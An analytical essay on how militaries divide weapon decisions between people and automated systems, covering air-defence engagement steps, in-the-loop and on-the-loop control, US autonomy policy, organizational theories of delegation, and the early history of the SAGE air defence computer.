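# Why militaries have handed decisions to automated systems, refused to, or taken them back

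## How a military decision is divided between people and machines

Military automation is the use of machines for work in war that people would otherwise do. Its most disputed use is choosing what to shoot at. Since the 1950s, armed forces have had machines that can identify targets, recommend shots and, in some cases, fire without a further human order. Some services adopted them eagerly, others resisted, and some gave a machine authority and withdrew it after an accident. Delegation means giving a machine the authority to make a decision that a person would otherwise make, and it can happen years before a battle or during one.

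Much of the record comes from air defence, which means finding and shooting down hostile aircraft, missiles and drones. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, studied twenty-eight air defence systems and found that machines took on more of the work because supersonic aircraft and better missiles left crews less time to react. This became an urgent worry for navies after Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying missiles in 1967. By the end of the 1970s the US Navy had accepted Phalanx, a shipboard gun that can detect an incoming missile and fire on it unaided. By 2017 at least 89 states operated air defence systems of some kind.

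Militaries have since begun using machines for intelligence analysis, target identification and drone operations. Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that AI was on the way to crowding out human decision-making in war. Whether that is true depends on what counts as making a decision, and a single shot involves several decisions.

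### One engagement, from detection to abort

A missile battery guarding an airfield has radars, a command module with computers and screens, launchers, and interceptor missiles.

The search radar sweeps the sky and picks up an echo. No person could do this unaided at the ranges involved. People decide where to put the radar, which way to point it and when to run it.

The computer then joins successive echoes into a track, a running record of one detected object's position, speed and assigned identity. It projects the object's path and calculates where an interceptor could meet it. An operator sees the track as a symbol on a screen, and much of what the operator will ever know about the object comes through that symbol.

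The next step is to identify the object. The machine can compare its speed and path with those of known threats, and check its position against the zones in which the battery may fire, which depend on data about the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft. It can also use IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because an airliner has no military code to send and a friendly pilot's equipment may be broken or switched off. A person can add information the computer lacks, such as a radio call from a neighbouring unit or the knowledge that a friendly squadron is due home. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) treats supplying this outside information as part of the human's work. Hawley is an engineering psychologist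 who spent more than 35 years on the US Army's air defence systems, chiefly the Patriot missile.

The decision to shoot has two parts: whether the object is hostile, and whether the unit may fire at it. The second depends on the rules of engagement, the orders in which higher command sets out when, where and against what a unit may use force. Rules based on an object's speed, location or heading are easy to write into software, but a rule that depends on hostile intent is not. If several objects arrive together, the computer ranks them by criteria that people programmed in advance. The unit also needs engagement authority, the right to order a shot, which a higher command can grant or withdraw. Hawley reports that the Air Force holds this authority for Patriot, an Army weapon.

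In semi-automatic mode, the system proposes a target and a person must order the launcher to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires on any target that meets the set criteria unless a person stops it. The Patriot missile system has both modes.

An operator may still have a decision to make after launch. A Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight if they realise in time that something is wrong. The operator of a gun such as Phalanx cannot stop rounds that have already left the barrel.

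### In the loop, on the loop, and neither

The "loop" in the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" is the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the US Air Force officer John Boyd described. A person is in the loop when the machine cannot act until that person approves. A person is on the loop when the machine acts by itself unless the person stops it, which engineers also call supervisory control. Under fully autonomous control, the machine does the whole job and nobody can intervene.

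The US Department of Defense uses slightly different categories in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09.

| What the person does | Form of control | Air defence setting | Category in the US directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each shot beforehand | In the loop | Semi-automatic mode | Semi-autonomous |
| Can stop a shot that will otherwise happen | On the loop | Automatic mode | Operator-supervised autonomous |
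| Cannot intervene | Fully autonomous | Automatic mode with nobody able to halt it | Autonomous |

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose its targets and attack them after someone has switched it on, with no operator having to do anything more. That definition covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons, so an American official and a campaigner against "autonomous weapons" may well mean different things by the phrase. International forums have no agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the disagreement as a practical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons.

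The American definition of "semi-autonomous" also depends on intention. It covers weapons that the department *intends* to use only against targets that an operator has selected. A weapon that is technically able to pick its own targets can therefore count as semi-autonomous because of a policy about its use, and a new policy could change that classification without any change to the hardware.

Bode and Watts use a finer scale, taken from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, with five levels running from most human control to least. At the first, people deliberate about a specific target before any attack. At the second, they choose from a list of targets that a program suggests. At the third, the program selects the target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, the program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack. At the fifth, the program selects and attacks without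 human involvement. Bode and Watts class the third level as "on the loop", because the person only reacts to the machine's choice. Hawley, however, describes Patriot's semi-automatic mode, in which a person must authorise each shot, as very much "in the loop". Common usage follows Hawley, but Bode and Watts have a good reason for their classification, discussed below.

### Four moments at which authority passes to a machine

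Authority can pass to the machine before or after the switch from semi-automatic to automatic, which is the moment of delegation most people would picture.

A military decision first passes to the machine when engineers write its logic. They fix what kinds of object the software can treat as a threat and what it does with ambiguous data. Under the 2023 directive, three senior Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three (two of them the same) must approve it again before it is fielded. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, including supervised ones that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack, provided that they fire at equipment and not at people. Most of what automatic air defence is for fits that description. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

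Before a battle, commanders and their staffs decide which zones are open for firing, what speeds and headings count as threatening, and how long the system may run. A commander who draws a wide zone decides many cases in advance that the crew will never discuss.

Then somebody switches a mode on. In the directive's definition this activation is the last human act that an autonomous weapon needs.

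Finally, a person who could stop the machine may let it proceed, either because it seems right or because they have only four seconds to read a screen full of symbols. Bode and Watts argue that at machine speed the difference between approving and vetoing can disappear, so that an operator whose approval the rules require has in practice only a short chance to object. They also argue that decades of this practice have taught states to regard a small human role as normal, although no one openly chose it. Their catalogue of open sources is better evidence of what the machines can do than of what officials have come to think acceptable, but such a shift is plausible because it could happen without anyone ordering it.

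The four moments also leave different kinds of evidence. Design reviews and rules of engagement produce documents, and a mode switch may appear in a log. When someone could have vetoed an action but didn't, the only evidence is usually that person's memory, and they may be facing an inquiry by the time they are asked about it.

### Formal authority and real control

Formal authority is the right to decide, while real control is the ability to change the outcome, which requires time, information and skill. People often have one without the other. For example, the Air Force has authority over Patriot, but Hawley notes that a unit facing a ballistic missile often has too little time to get permission from above, so the Air Force cannot evaluate each shot before the unit fires, although it can forbid firing.

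Consider an operator in semi-automatic mode who approves every recommendation within a few seconds. Formally nothing is missing. The person is in the loop, the weapon is semi-autonomous, and no missile leaves without a human order. A Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* took this line for the whole American force, maintaining that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop and that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command. (The directive's text is looser than that. It asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it allows weapons that fire under supervision alone.)

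An operator's record of approving every recommendation does not by itself show whether the operator controls anything. If the machine is wrong in 2 percent of its recommendations, an operator who catches every error and never refuses a sound recommendation would still approve 20 in a row about two times in three. Over 100 recommendations, the chance of an unbroken run of approvals falls to about 13 percent. A long unbroken run is therefore grounds for suspicion, but a short one means little. Fast approvals are ambiguous too, because an expert who has watched a track for five minutes may need only two seconds when the prompt appears.

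The important question is whether the operator would have refused a bad recommendation. This is hard to observe in war, but trainers can test it in an exercise by inserting false targets and counting the refusals. Without such a test, one can check whether the operator meets the three conditions for refusing that Bode and Watts name. The operator must understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation outside, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice instead of trusting it. Even a conscientious operator fails the second condition if the track on the screen is the only source of information, because a wrong track can look the same as a right one.

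Hawley argues that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever mode it is set to. American air defence has long required "positive human control", but in Hawley's experience nobody ever defined the term clearly, and developers and users felt they had met the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the console. The newer phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has also lacked a clear definition, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Senate panel's proposal would define it by requiring human supervision, means of stopping an attack, fail-safes for manual control, monitoring data, and records of how the system selected targets. Most of these are equipment, and a crew could have all of them but still lack the training or time to use them.

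People can also influence a decision to fire without having the authority to make it. An engineer who sets a classification threshold has no authority to order a shot and may never see the weapon fire, but that threshold can affect every later engagement.

### Who "the military" is

"The military" includes at least five groups, which may disagree about automation. Operators sit at the console and may be blamed for a wrong shot. Commanders have to protect a base or a ship and answer for its loss. The separate services have their own weapons and their own people at risk. When the Air Force holds authority over an Army missile, for example, any aircraft hit by mistake is quite likely to belong to the Air Force.

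Political leaders disagree about how quickly to revise the Pentagon's directive. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, with the stated aim of removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the secretary of defense to object that a hasty revision risked civilian deaths and fratricide, the killing of one's own or allied forces by mistake. Gallego also raised a less familiar concern, that the United States could lose its bases in an allied country after an accident there, and that an enemy might provoke an accident to bring this about.

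Bode and Watts quote a complaint in a British parliamentary report that defence companies play up the autonomy of their products in marketing and play it down before bodies such as the United Nations. Marketing brochures and diplomatic statements are therefore both poor evidence of how much a weapon does on its own.

Two terms from psychology describe how the person at the console can go wrong. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, so heavy reliance on a machine that is nearly always right does not qualify. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the bias into errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong instruction. Algorithm aversion is the reverse, rejecting a machine's output although it is more reliable than the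 alternative. It can be just as deadly in air defence, where Hawley warns that operators who under-trust the automation during a mass missile attack may hold it back until the attack overwhelms them. Both terms presuppose that somebody knows how accurate the machine is, so refusing to use a machine that nobody has tested does not count as algorithm aversion.

The evidence on why militaries give machines authority, withhold it or take it back comes from theories of military organizations, archives and memoirs, accident inquiries, testimony, comparisons between services and weapons, experiments and surveys, and reporting from current wars.

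## What theories of military organizations predict

The theories relevant to military automation come from political science, sociology and engineering. Researchers developed most of them to explain something else, such as nuclear command, reactor accidents or doctrine between the world wars. Together they describe seven pressures on a service deciding how much authority to give a machine, and each pressure implies evidence one could look for in the record.

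| Pressure | How it works | What one should then see |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and saturation | Attacks leave people too little time, or bring too many targets at once | Automatic modes appear first against the fastest threats, and crews switch them off when the threat passes |
| Crew and weight | Machines replace people who cost money and take up room | Automation comes with smaller crews, even in tasks with plenty of time |
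| Professional identity | Officers protect the work that defines them | Two services with the same task treat the same machine differently |
| Rivalry between services | A machine can win a mission or keep it | Interest rises when another service bids for the mission |
| Leaders' distrust | Leaders fear that subordinates will act without orders | Locks and central control multiply where leaders trust officers least |
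| Fear of blame | People choose what they can best defend afterwards | Policy follows publicity, and who died, more than the technical cause |
| Accidents | A wrong shot reveals a danger that planners had missed | The service restricts the machine in ways that match the cause investigators found |

Several of these influences can affect the same ship in the same year. To judge how much they change a decision, it helps to know what a service would do if it cared only about the result.

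### A rule for when to fire

Let p be the chance that a track is hostile, M the loss from letting a hostile object through, and F the loss from killing a friend. If the unit holds fire, its expected loss is pM. If it fires, its expected loss is (1 − p)F. Firing is better when pM exceeds (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p exceeds F/(F + M).

Two invented examples show how widely this threshold can vary. If a nuclear warhead would kill 500,000 people and a mistaken shot would kill the five crew of a military aircraft, the threshold is 5/500,005, or about one in 100,000, so the defence should fire at almost anything that might be a warhead. If the object is either a drone that would kill ten people at a base or an airliner with 200 on board, the threshold is 200/210, and the unit should hold fire until it is about 95 percent sure that the object is a drone. Engineers designed the American Safeguard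 system of the 1970s for the nuclear case, whereas a Patriot battery can face very different threats on the same day.

A machine can estimate p from its sensors, but no sensor measures M or F. Lindsay, in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, calls estimating values like p "prediction" and setting values like M and F "judgment". In Lindsay's example, a weather program can forecast rain but cannot decide whether you should carry an umbrella, because that depends on how much you mind getting wet. In air defence, the judgment also depends on who makes it, because a base commander cares most about M, while the service whose aircraft share the sky cares more about F.

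The time available limits how good the estimate of p can be. A missile first seen at 25 kilometres and flying at 300 metres a second arrives in about 83 seconds. If the interceptor has to hit it at least 3 kilometres out, it must do so within about 73 seconds. If the interceptor's flight takes 5 seconds and the radar and computer need 10 to build a reliable track, a person has about 58 seconds to think. If four missiles arrive together and one operator takes them in turn, each gets less than 15 seconds. Tripling the speed to 900 metres a second cuts the time for a single missile to about 9 seconds, roughly a sixth rather than a third, because the fixed delays do not shrink.

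Even when a crew is short of time, delegating the decision to fire may not be the better choice, because the machine makes mistakes too. Suppose a hurried crew fails to stop 30 percent of hostile objects and the machine fails to stop 5 percent, but the machine fires at one friendly track in 1,000 and the crew at only one in 10,000. Let M be the harm from missing a hostile object and F the harm from firing at a friendly one. If one track in 100 is hostile, delegation is better as long as M is more than about a third of F. If only one track in 10,000 is hostile, as might be true near a busy airport on a quiet day, M would have to be more than about 36 times F. Only the traffic differs between the two cases, so a service that followed this arithmetic would change modes often.

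The best objection to speed as an explanation for automation is that services partly choose how little time they have. A ship's radar detects a low-flying missile late because of the curve of the earth, but a radar in an aircraft would detect it much earlier. A navy that spends its money on automatic guns instead is making a choice, not just responding to the missile's speed. Speed is also a reason to move the decision closer to the weapon, but not necessarily to a machine. Leaders can authorise an officer on the spot to decide through pre-delegation, which a chapter in *Understanding Cyber Conflict* describes as authorising military action in advance without knowing exactly when and how it will happen.

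### Crews, costs and pilots

A warship has a fixed number of bunks, and an uncrewed aircraft needs no seats, oxygen or armour for a crew. These savings would make automation attractive to a military even if it did not need to respond faster to enemy missiles. In *Looking back to look forward*, the political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald argue from past wars that autonomous systems may be most revolutionary in reducing economic and political costs.

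It is less certain that automation will save money. Vardiman, a US Navy fellow at the Atlantic Council, favours automation that saves manpower but warns that it will not necessarily lower the military budget. One reason, according to Lindsay, is that computers have always created work for people who design interfaces, repair faults and keep data in order. For example, a navy might remove ten sailors from a ship and hire twelve contractors ashore. If cost were the motive, we would expect the service to lose interest in automation when costs didn't fall.

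Professional identity should slow automation, at least of the work that officers define themselves by. According to the defence website War on the Rocks, a pilot has always held the most senior post in the US Air Force, which explains why the service resists automation that takes control from pilots and prefers to call its drones "remotely piloted". Army officers define themselves by deploying to war, so they object to operating an aircraft from another continent and care much less about whether a person or a machine flies it.

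The pilots' own service, the Air Force, bought most of the large American drones, which is hard to reconcile with this theory. Hutto, in a review of *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, summarises one answer, that the Air Force took on drone missions because it has been insecure about its standing as an independent service. This explanation, which relies on rivalry between services, may well be right. But if theorists can cite identity whenever a service refuses a machine and rivalry whenever it accepts one, no outcome can count against them. For the explanation to be useful, they must specify beforehand whether officers will feel more threatened by the loss of their role as pilots or by the loss of their budget.

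### Change from outside or from inside

These disputes rest on an older one about who changes a military. Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), argued that armed services like their routines and seldom reform themselves, so large changes tend to come when civilian leaders, frightened by a rival or a defeat, intervene and find an officer willing to help. His favourite example was British air defence before 1940, which ministers pressed on an air force that preferred bombers. Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), argued that peacetime change comes from inside the service, when respected senior officers form a new idea of how to win and then create a path to promotion for younger officers who practise it. On Rosen's account, British airmen had been working on fighter defence since the First World War, and the ministers sped up that work.

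Posen's theory predicts that a service will accept an automated system after an outside shock and a civilian order. But ministers rarely know enough to specify a weapon's settings, and an order to "automate" leaves most of the decisions described earlier to officers and engineers. Rosen's theory predicts that a service will accept such a system when the people who run it can become generals. Promotion takes a generation, however, while a crew can switch a mode in a second. Both were writing about doctrine, the general plan for how a force will fight, and neither theory explains much about a setting that a captain may change twice in one watch.

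Schneider and Macdonald draw on both traditions in *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), a history of how the United States acquired its unmanned weapons. At the book's launch at the Hoover Institution, Schneider said service identity was the main reason the services buy some technologies and not others. Over the past thirty years, two beliefs have guided choices about new technology where identity did not. One is that the right technology produces sudden leaps in military power. Andrew Marshall, who ran a small Pentagon office without a large budget, spread this belief by teaching officers and academics who later gained influence. The other, which officers such as Colin Powell took from Vietnam, is that Americans will support a war only if few Americans die in it. Macdonald judged the second belief firmer because officers had learned it in the field rather than from a report.

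The belief about casualties may be false. In the Hoover Institution's account of the launch, Schneider cites research suggesting that Americans are averse to casualties mainly in wars they do not believe in or that they expect to lose. This does not weaken the theory, which requires only that the people who controlled budgets held the belief.

Hutto mainly objects that the causal process remains ambiguous. The book credits persuasive individuals, yet the technologies they favoured stagnated whenever they did not suit the war being fought, so the wars may have decided which technologies advanced. Coventry (2026), reviewing the book in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, points out that it says almost nothing about the CIA, which pioneered the Predator drone. Because the CIA is outside the armed services, it would have been a good test of a theory about service identity.

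An unmanned weapon is not necessarily an automated one. Most of the American drones that Schneider and Macdonald describe are remotely controlled by a person who chooses each target from a safe distance. Fear of casualties explains why a service would take the pilot out of the aircraft, but not why it would automate the pilot's decisions, unless an enemy can jam the radio link or one person has to manage more aircraft than they can follow.

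### Leaders who do not trust their officers

Political leaders with nuclear weapons want them always to work when ordered and never to go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never problem. Meeting both goals is hard because most measures that help with one make the other harder to achieve. A lock that needs a code from the capital will stop a rogue officer, but it will also stop a loyal one after an attack has destroyed the capital. Control is "assertive" when the weapons stay unusable until leaders release them, and "delegative" when officers can fire if they lose contact with those leaders.

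Feaver expected leaders to delegate control of nuclear weapons where stable relations between civilians and soldiers let them trust the military, and to keep tight control where the army has a history of coups. Feaver also expected states that feared a sudden or disabling attack to delegate more. Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, tested both predictions on India and Pakistan, whose nuclear arrangements did not exist when Feaver wrote and so could not have shaped the theory. India has had no coup attempts since independence, yet its civilians keep the warheads apart from the missiles, and arming a weapon requires two codes. Pakistan has had long periods of military rule, yet its officers in the field appear physically able to assemble and release weapons. Both results are the reverse of what Feaver predicted from trust, and the threats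 the two countries faced explained the difference only weakly.

Two countries are too few to refute the theory, and Pakistan is an unusual test of it. Arceneaux notes that the usual terms assume civilians assert or delegate control. Generals who run the government have less reason to protect themselves against the army. *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (Narang 2019) also classifies Pakistan differently, as keeping tight control of its nuclear weapons in peacetime but likely to loosen it early in a crisis. Narang claims more generally that every nuclear state eventually delegates control over nuclear use, and that states differ in when they do so. China seems to plan to wait until after it has absorbed a nuclear strike, while American submarine crews in the Cold War could have fired without any contact with Washington.

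Narang uses "delegate" to mean giving up the *ability* to stop a weapon's use, regardless of who holds formal authority. A study that records only an air defence system's peacetime setting may likewise miss the delegation that matters, because that delegation will happen on the first night of a war.

Predicting what leaders who distrust their subordinates will delegate to machines requires knowing how they expect those subordinates to fail. A leader who fears that officers will fire too readily has reason to automate the refusal to fire, for example with a coded lock on a warhead. If the fear is instead that officers will hesitate or be dead, the leader has reason to automate the firing.

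### Blame, accidents and redundancy

Fear of blame can make an operator's own F and M in the firing rule very different from the country's. An operator who shoots down an airliner may face a court martial, while one who hesitates and lets a missile through may be killed or may share the blame with a dozen others. Lindsay observes that militaries hold commanders and soldiers accountable for their decisions and expect them to explain those decisions, which is difficult if the machine cannot provide the reasons for its choice of target.

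It is less clear whether the prospect of an inquiry encourages or discourages automation. An operator might welcome automatic mode because the shot can then be attributed to the machine, or refuse it because the operator could be blamed for switching it on. Like the explanations based on identity and rivalry, this one is useful only if one first establishes who would have to face the inquiry.

Organizations can also change these personal consequences on purpose. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts spent time aboard American aircraft carriers for *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) and found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck could halt operations without asking anyone. Sailors who did so were often praised publicly if they were right and were not penalized if they were wrong.

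Their study was a reply to a more pessimistic theory from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Writing after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that accidents are "normal" in systems with two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) define both in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot quickly see. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly changes others, leaving no slack to recover. Perrow called accidents "normal" because he thought that one would eventually happen, however rarely, from a combination of small faults that each looked harmless. In an air defence battery, the combination might be a failed IFF reply, a slightly wrong track and a crew with 9 seconds to decide.

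Perrow argues that adding safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest of the system. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. A human who must approve each shot is also a safeguard that can interact with the rest of the system. Designers may be less careful with the machine's checks because they expect the operator to catch its mistakes, and the operator may be less careful because the machine has already checked the target.

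The high-reliability theorists answered that some organizations do dangerous work every day with very few disasters. They believed that well-designed organizations "can compensate for well-known human frailties", as the political scientist Scott Sagan put it in a passage quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019). Rochlin and colleagues traced the aircraft carriers' safety record to constant training, authority that moves to whoever is closest to the danger, and wariness of new equipment. Sailors logged data from sophisticated radars with grease pencils, and crews changed a proven method only after some unit had shown an improvement at sea. When the Navy cut one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the risks to people and equipment rose visibly. The theory suggests that a service like this would adopt automation late, test it in the field and let junior people stop it.

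Dulac and colleagues criticize both camps. They argue that Perrow treated redundancy as the only remedy, when engineers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling. They also argue that carriers are not tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, because in peacetime an officer can delay a landing or send an aircraft elsewhere. The carrier researchers watched crews whose main goal was to land aircraft safely, but in combat safety has to compete with the mission. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that flight operations are only one part of what a carrier does, so their record need not hold for the whole ship, let alone the Navy. Rochlin and colleagues, by contrast, presented carriers as tightly coupled. If specialists cannot agree on whether a flight deck is tightly coupled, a believer in normal accidents can always say that a system that stayed safe was loosely coupled.

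Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) tested the two theories on American nuclear forces, where high-reliability theory seemed most likely to hold because the forces had money, discipline and every reason to be careful. Sagan found more close calls than that theory would suggest in the records of the Cuban missile crisis, a 1968 bomber crash in Greenland and false warnings of attack. Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear policy, describes one of them, the test flight of an Atlas missile over the Pacific during the Cuban crisis. Testing missiles and watching for launches were both routine, but together they could have been disastrous if the Soviet Union had had a warning satellite in orbit at the time.

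An obvious objection to Sagan's argument is that no accidental nuclear war has happened. Sagan's opponents can credit the safeguards for each near miss that did not lead to war, while Sagan can credit luck, and there has been no series of such wars from which to estimate the odds. On policy, Sagan favored slack, arguing in *On the Brink* that no American nuclear goal requires keeping more than a thousand weapons on a hair trigger.

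Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, applies normal-accident theory to weapons that fire by themselves. He measures risk by how likely a failure is and how much damage follows before a person can correct it. A person in the loop can stop the harm after one engagement. Without that person, the weapon may repeat the same mistake until it runs out of ammunition, and other weapons with the same software may do so at the same time. F in the firing rule must then cover more than the loss of one friendly aircraft. If a battery fires every 5 seconds and its crew needs 30 seconds to understand that something is wrong, it will have launched about six times by then.

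### Stable data and agreed judgment

Most of these theories are about why a service would want automation, but Lindsay is more concerned with where it works. Machines predict well when they have plentiful, representative data and when the people using them agree on what they want. Both conditions depend on institutions such as common standards, shared procedures and an authority that settles disputes. Commerce has many of these institutions, but in war the enemy hides and deceives, the situation changes, and even allies disagree about aims. Lindsay therefore expects automation to succeed in the most bureaucratic parts of the military, such as logistics, personnel and medicine, and to disappoint in open combat.

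Lindsay takes eight conditions for successful machine learning from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell and finds nearly all of them hard to meet in war. They include clearly defined inputs and outputs, clear feedback, no need to explain a decision, and a problem that does not change quickly. If AI sped up war, as many people expect, it would make that last condition harder to meet, because its training data would go out of date sooner.

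The shortage of time that makes a military service want automation can also prevent it from making the automation reliable. In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for automated defence against ballistic missiles. Its advocates justified automation by the speed of an attack. Parnas replied that nobody could write reliable software for targets and decoys whose behaviour would be unknown until the battle, or test it realistically beforehand. Military software normally becomes reliable because people fix it while it is in use, and Parnas recalled programmers flying out to Navy ships by helicopter to do this. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

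The best objection to Lindsay is that militaries adopt automation without waiting for good conditions. A navy that expects sea-skimming missiles has few recordings of real attacks, but it may still switch on an automatic gun because it would otherwise lose the ship. A theory of where automation works is therefore a poor guide to where militaries adopt it. The argument also risks being circular, since it is easy to call a task "institutionalized" after a machine has succeeded at it. Lindsay was writing when ChatGPT was new, and some of the eight conditions, such as the absence of long chains of reasoning, reflected the software of the time. Better software does not remove the problems of a deceptive enemy and disputed aims, which other conditions address.

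### Pulling the explanations apart

An automatic gun on a destroyer can respond to a fast missile and also reduces the number of sailors needed, so the purchase alone doesn't show whether the navy wanted speed or crew savings. Whether militaries automate a slow, dull task on a crowded ship would be a better test of the savings explanation, and whether they automate the defense of a land base with soldiers to spare against a fast threat would be a better test of the speed explanation. Cases in which investigators clear the machine but the service restricts it anyway help distinguish explanations based on blame from those based on learning.

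Few scholars have run such tests. Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, found that the frameworks Feaver and Sagan built just after the Cold War were still the most direct accounts of nuclear command. Theory also cannot supply the values of M and F. A crew may hold fire because its officers dislike the machine or because they give great weight to avoiding friendly fire. An outsider can distinguish these reasons only from what the officers wrote or said before anyone knew how the engagement would end.

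## Archives and memoirs: the first command computers, 1950s to 1960s

In the 1950s the US Air Force and the US Navy each began building computers to manage air defence. The Air Force's SAGE (Semiautomatic Ground Environment) was a network of computer centres for finding and intercepting Soviet bombers over North America. The Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS) did similar work aboard ships. Letters, plans and briefings survive from before anyone knew how the systems would turn out, and some of the builders later wrote memoirs. These records can show what officers wanted, the order of events, and what each side gave up to get its way.

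### What SAGE automated

Before SAGE, radar operators read out aircraft positions over voice lines to people who plotted them by hand. In January 1953, Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that MIT ran under an Air Force contract, proposed dividing the work between people and a central computer. *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar 2019) describes the plan. Radars would send their data down telephone lines to the computer, which would turn the echoes into tracks and compare each track with flight plans and IFF replies to help operators identify it. The computer would then recommend which fighter, missile or gun should take which target, but a person would make the decision and so remain in the loop. Once a fighter was in the air, the computer would calculate its course and send it by radio data link to the pilot or straight to the autopilot. A controller on the ground would be on the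 loop, stepping in only if something looked wrong.

Lincoln's engineers argued that machines were better at routine comparisons and arithmetic, while people were better at recognising complex patterns and handling rare events. But the computer's speed limited what people could do with their share of the work. Its program had to finish a pass every 15 seconds, the time a standard search radar took to turn once. A bomber flying at 500 knots covers nearly 4 kilometres in that time. If too many aircraft appeared, each pass would take longer and the tracks would fall behind the aircraft. In extreme cases, Volmar notes, the operators' screens would go dark and the computer would never register some of their commands. So operators could lose the ability to overrule the machine during a mass raid, which the Air Force was buying it to handle. Crews working by hand had been able to lighten their load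 by leaving out reports they judged unimportant.

### A computer in search of a problem

Volmar argues that the solution SAGE offered partly came before the problem. The usual explanation is that the Air Force bought a computer because the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and hand plotting was too slow to cope with a mass raid. But Whirlwind, the MIT computer from which SAGE grew, began in 1944 as a Navy project for training pilots. By 1949 the Navy wanted to stop paying for it, and its designer, Jay Forrester, had been circulating papers on other military uses. An Air Force advisory committee under the MIT physicist George Valley learned of Whirlwind at almost the same time and wanted it for handling radar data. A RAND Corporation analyst who interviewed SAGE staff in 1963 reported a common view that the system "was designed backward".

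To explain this, Volmar uses the "garbage can" model of organizations, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972. In this model, problems, solutions, decision makers and occasions for deciding arrive separately. People match a solution to a problem largely because both come up at the same time, and afterwards they describe the choice as if the problem had led them to it.

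A model like this could be made to fit almost any purchase, but it does imply that the official justification will tend to come late, as it did for SAGE. The laboratory's contract dates from August 1951, and the order releasing research money for an air defence computer dates from March 1953. Air Force regulations called for a statement of military need before either, but the one for SAGE appeared only in February 1955. Until then the programme ran on a requirement written for a different project. Late paperwork is common in urgent programmes, so this is only moderate evidence for the model.

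The contest with a rival system is better evidence. In September 1952 engineers at the University of Michigan proposed the Air Defense Integrated System (ADIS). Operators would still enter tracks by hand, but the equipment would store them electronically and pass them automatically between the existing control centres, replacing voice reports, the largest source of errors and delays. Air Defense Command, the part of the Air Force that would have to use the winning system, asked for ADIS the next month. ADIS fitted the command's existing organization, whereas Lincoln's plan would put control of a whole region in one computer centre.

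The two sides also disagreed about when each system would be ready. Lincoln promised a working system in 1955, but Michigan's supporters thought 1958 to 1960 was more likely. Forrester replied that Michigan had no working equipment and would not be ready before 1958 either. In January 1953 MIT's president, James Killian, threatened to withdraw the university from the work and asked for an outside review of the two systems. By May, months before the reviewers finished, the Air Force had dropped ADIS. Killian's threat may not have been decisive, because Michigan was also struggling to find a manufacturer. Western Electric, the firm best suited to the job, had returned the specifications without comment. Volmar could not tell from the surviving papers who made the decision.

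The first SAGE sector began operating in 1958, as the doubters had predicted. Volmar concludes that the officers who preferred ADIS acted more from experience and caution than from stubborn conservatism.

The best explanation for Lincoln's win is that MIT had powerful friends in the office of the secretary of the Air Force and Michigan did not. Speed explains why the Air Force wanted some kind of automation, but not why it chose Lincoln, because both proposals offered that. Crew savings don't explain the choice either. Lincoln told Air Defense Command that its system would not reduce manpower, possibly because generals guarded their troop numbers almost as fiercely as their budgets.

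The Air Force had planned 46 direction centres but built 22. By 1962 the programme cost $2 billion a year. The Soviet Union had meanwhile put its money into missiles, which SAGE could not stop and which could easily destroy SAGE's centres.

### Pilots, the Army and the right to choose the machine

Pilots had an obvious interest in a computer that could steer their aircraft, but they seldom wrote the memos that headquarters kept. Discussing the work of linking SAGE to the F-102 interceptor, Volmar mentions in a footnote that unreliable data links played a part in several fatal accidents. A pilot who knew about those accidents had good reason to distrust the link, apart from any pride in flying.

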